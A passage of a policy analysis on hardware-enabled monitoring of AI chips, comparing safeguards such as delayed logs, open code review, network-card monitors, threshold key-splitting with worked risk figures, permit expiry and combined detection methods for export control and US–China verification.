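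Detailed logs could also stay with the host. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares this to an aircraft's black box, which investigators open only after an incident. Another option is to release the logs after a delay, when they no longer contain a developer's latest secrets. A six-month delay would hide current training runs from a spy, but inspectors might not learn of a forbidden run until months after it finished.

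### Publishing the code and testing it together

Nvidia has published the code of the Fleet Intelligence program that customers install, and customers can save a sample of the output to see what the program sends. This helps them check the program for hidden functions, but it does not cover the GPU's firmware or the Nvidia service that decides whether a chip has passed attestation. A Chinese customer would still have to trust Nvidia on both.

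Petrie and colleagues want much more openness for a shared system. Experts from each side would review every design decision together and investigate any that the designers could not justify. They would also take sample components apart and compare them with the published plans, as nuclear laboratories have proposed for warhead detectors. *Technical Options* estimates that designing an open monitoring processor would take 10 to 40 person-years. Neither proposal reports a test in which American and Chinese engineers examined the same device.

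Open review makes falsification and takeover harder, because more people can find hidden functions and mistakes. It also lets attackers study the code, and a state agency that found a flaw might keep it secret.

Some monitoring methods work only if their details stay secret. For example, software might recognise forbidden training from patterns in a cluster's power use. If the software is public, a developer can adjust a forbidden job until the software no longer flags it. *Technical Options* suggests keeping old usage logs and searching them again with improved software, so that a cheat would also risk being caught by methods that did not exist when the job ran.

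Publishing the full design of the chips themselves would meet stronger objections. Nvidia has strong commercial reasons to keep its GPU designs secret, and the US government would be very unlikely to let the company give China the plans for a chip whose sale it restricts. One compromise is to keep the GPU's design secret and publish only the design of a small monitoring device beside it.

### Putting the monitor in a separate device

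*Technical Options* considers a server's network card the most promising place for such a monitor. The card connects the server to the rest of the data centre, and Amazon already uses its own cards as a security barrier between customers. Engineers could replace a faulty card without replacing the GPU, and inspectors could take sample cards apart without damaging any AI chips. If an intruder took over a card, the owner could remove it, provided the GPU did not need the card's approval to run.

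A network card can monitor only the traffic that enters or leaves the server. For an H100, that is up to 128 gigabytes a second, while the chip exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its own memory. *Technical Options* roughly estimates that encrypting the outside traffic would take about 0.5 percent of the chip's computing power, and encrypting the memory traffic about 11 percent. Using the network card takes less computing power partly because it covers less traffic, but that traffic may be enough to enforce a limit on large training runs, since those runs have to send data between servers.

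A host could remove the card or connect the servers by another route, so the monitor needs seals, locks or cameras. *Technical Options* estimates that adapting existing tamper-evidence methods to AI servers would take 2 to 10 person-years and produce results within 1 to 3 years. It also warns that people have reportedly defeated some of the seals used in nuclear monitoring. Large cloud companies have their own network hardware, which would be expensive to replace.

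A separate monitoring device that can decrypt the traffic between servers also creates a new risk, because anyone who compromises it may be able to copy the model. A device that only measured the amount of data would be much less useful to a thief, but inspectors could not use it to learn what the data was for.

### Splitting authority among several key holders

Any system that issues permits or updates needs someone to sign them. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, argues that whoever holds the key for signing licences is the real governing authority. Splitting that authority prevents any holder from acting alone.

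There are two ways to require several holders to approve a chip update. *Technical Options* describes giving each holder a separate key. The chip accepts the update once it counts enough valid signatures, and anyone can see who signed. The other way is to divide one secret key into shares. The holders then compute a signature together without reassembling the key, and the scheme stays secure as long as no more than a set number of them are corrupt (NIST, 2026). The chip needs to store only one public number, but the signature may not show which holders took part.

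Suppose there are three holders. Over a year, each has a 5 percent chance of losing its key to a thief and a 10 percent chance of refusing to sign, and all of these events are independent. If any two signatures are enough, a thief needs at least two keys:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7 percent

The system is deadlocked if at least two holders refuse:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 percent

If all three must sign, the thief needs every key, and the chance of getting them all is 0.05³, or about 0.01 percent. But a single refusal blocks a signature, and the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent.

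| Who must sign | Chance of takeover | Chance of deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| One holder, with no others | 5% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 14% | 0.1% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.01% | 27% |

Requiring signatures from two of three holders carries less risk of both forgery and deadlock than relying on a single holder. Requiring all three makes sense only if a forged signature would do far more damage than a missing one. For monthly permits, where a missing signature shuts down working computers, the 27 percent chance of deadlock under that rule would be intolerable.

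The internet has for years used split authority to protect the root key of its address system, which computers use to detect forged addresses. Kolkman (2017), one of seven key-holders at a site in Culpeper, Virginia, calls the signing ceremonies "remarkably uneventful" in *29th DNSSEC Root Signing Ceremony*. Staff need three of seven smart cards to activate the device that holds the key, according to Stackscale's *Root DNSSEC KSK ceremony*. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) explains that the device is never online and can destroy the key if someone tampers with the device. IANA, which manages the key, publishes the ceremonies' scripts, audit logs and photographs in *DNSSEC Information*.

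With the same odds as before, a three-of-seven rule would give a 0.4 percent chance of takeover and a 0.02 percent chance of deadlock, both lower than under a two-of-three rule. But the cards only activate a device, and that device is in an American building. The cards protect against a few dishonest holders, but China might reasonably doubt that they would protect against the US government.

These figures assume that the holders are independent, which fails if one state can compel several of them. Suppose two of the three are an American regulator and an American company, and Washington can force both to sign or to refuse. They then act as one holder with enough signatures to meet the two-of-three rule, so the chance of takeover is 5 percent and the chance of deadlock is 10 percent, the same as with a single holder. Requiring all three signatures would lower the chance of takeover to 0.25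 percent but raise the chance of deadlock to 19 percent.

The Clipper chip had this weakness because both holders of its keys answered to the president. Investigators needed both halves of a chip's key, as NIST explained. NIST itself held one half, and a division of the Treasury held the other. The administration later looked for holders outside the Cabinet departments, according to NIST's answers to the Senate.

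A shared technical flaw can have the same effect as compulsion. If one flaw has a 1 percent chance of exposing all three keys, the chance of takeover under the all-three rule rises from 0.01 percent to about 1 percent. The holders should therefore use different equipment and answer to different governments. For the United States and China, the hardest part would be finding a third holder that neither could pressure.

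Root-key ceremonies show that split control can work for decades-old internet infrastructure, but nobody is known to have used it for AI chip permits. The methods for dividing a key are still under review. NIST published a call for such schemes in January 2026 and scheduled 24 preview talks on them for September and October.

### Setting expiry dates

Expiry dates limit how long a stolen permit or a known flaw is useful. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which each security block on a chip creates a new random number and accepts only a permit made for that number, so a thief cannot reuse an old permit. *Technical Options* adds that a permit could specify the oldest software version a chip may run, so with three-month permits, an owner could put off fixing a flaw for up to three months. Sites kept offline for security could receive permits through a data diode,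 a one-way link.

But whoever controls renewal can also stop the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats this as an advantage, because governments could use it to pause AI development.

*International Security Applications* proposes requiring every holder to approve new rules but only a majority to renew existing ones. With the three holders in the example, the chance that a thief could impose new rules would be about 0.01 percent. The chance that chips stopped for lack of a renewal would be 2.8 percent, compared with 27 percent if renewals also had to be unanimous.

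The voting rule is an improvement, but two of the three key holders could still threaten to withhold a renewal unless the third made concessions. They could also agree to stricter rules in public and then secretly extend the old rules for their own chips. The paper suggests keeping each signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs, which would expose contradictory approvals, but the details need more research. The voting rule does not help if the United States and China are the only holders, because a majority would require both.

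An expired chip could fall back to a limited mode instead of stopping, but nobody could fix a flaw in that mode without the owner's cooperation. A system that only reports compliance avoids this problem because the chip can keep working while inspectors reject its outdated reports.

A regulator can also delete location logs after 90 days instead of five years, which would leave a thief only about 5 percent as much history to steal. But the diversion alleged in the Super Micro case peaked in April and May 2025, and the Commerce Department's check came in December, when a 90-day rule would already have erased the spring logs. The regulator could keep only the records of failed checks for longer, but those would give a thief a list of suspects.

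### Combining independent methods

A second check may catch a smuggler who can defeat the first. Suppose timing checks miss 20 percent of diverted chips and random return requests miss 30 percent. If the misses are independent, only 6 percent of diverted chips escape both.

The misses may not be independent. Suppose smugglers have extracted the keys of 10 percent of the diverted chips, and a stolen key is enough to pass either check. If the remaining misses are independent, about 12 percent of diverted chips escape both checks, twice as many as before. An inspector's visit to examine the hardware would add more protection than another check that relies on the same key.

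A suspicious timing result would lead to video checks, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each camera in view of another so that anyone who tampers with one appears on the other. They rate the methods separately, and the simulations by Georgetown's CSET also compared methods rather than testing a combination against people trying to beat it. The protection a combined system would give is therefore still a matter of judgement.

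Combining methods has drawbacks for honest owners. If two checks each wrongly flag 2 percent of honest chips, together they flag almost 4 percent. Each method also creates records that a rival could steal.

More inspections of known sites cannot find a secret one. Avellar and Grunewald cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme partly because it relied heavily on routine inspections of facilities. The agency later began drawing on a broad range of information about each state.

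### Comparing the safeguards

The table shows how each safeguard changes the risk of the four failures, compared with a system that keeps detailed records in one government database and has a single key holder.

| Safeguard | Reading | Falsification | Takeover | Copying | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report only a region | Lower | Harder to investigate | No change | No change | Nvidia's tool shows the country; private proofs are theoretical |
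| No disabling function | No change | No change | Much lower | Less harmful | Already true of Nvidia's location software |
| Records outside government | Smaller but more frequent losses | Higher if companies check themselves | No change | No change | Companies hold such data; no accredited chip auditors exist |
| Open code and joint tests | No change | Lower | Lower | Easier | Nvidia published one program; proposals report no US–China test |
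| Separate device | Higher if it can decrypt traffic | Lower with good seals, higher without | Lower | No change | Amazon uses network cards for security; the monitor is a proposal |
| Split authority | No change | Harder to forge approvals | Lower, with a risk of deadlock | No change | Used for the internet's root key |
| Expiry dates | Lower if records expire | Stolen permits and old flaws last less long | Higher if one party controls renewal | No change | Proposals for AI chips |
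| Independent methods | Higher | Lower | No change | No change | Ratings and simulations of single methods |

### Safeguards that conflict

In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) warn that the aims behind different governance tools can conflict, and they do not expect one system to use every tool. In chip monitoring, deleting logs protects the host but prevents inspectors from searching them again with better software. Reporting only a chip's region makes a stolen log less useful but removes details that a second method could have confirmed.

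How to resolve many of these conflicts should depend on the system's purpose. American enforcers can keep their methods secret from smugglers, but an agreement with China would need open methods, even if openness made some of them easier to evade. A single system for both purposes would either reveal too much to smugglers or hide too much from Chinese inspectors. Two separate systems could still share parts, such as an open network card, while American enforcers kept their choice of inspection targets secret.

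### Why no design prevents copying

A rival can adopt a monitoring tool without adopting its safeguards. Beijing could take an open-source location program, make it report exact addresses instead of countries, and add a permit system. Keeping the American code secret would not help much, because the timing check relies on a simple, public principle. Reuel and colleagues also warn that governments could use hardware monitoring to watch people who use chips for legitimate purposes.

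The original idea for FlexHEG was meant to address some of these problems by having the first version of the rules limit all later versions, so that no update could add a backdoor or force a chip to report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this is probably infeasible, at least in early devices. Designers would have to define a "backdoor" or a "kill switch" precisely enough for a machine to recognise one, and the firmware that enforced the definition would have to be right from the start because nobody could change it. Even if they succeeded, Huawei could build chips without the limit.

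Leaving out a disabling function at least reduces the harm from copying, because a rival that copies the system gets only a way to locate chips. Countries that buy from both sides could go further and allow a supplier's location check only if it reports no more than the chip's country and cannot disable the chip. Malaysia, for example, could apply the same rule to Nvidia and Huawei if it had enough bargaining power to make both accept it.
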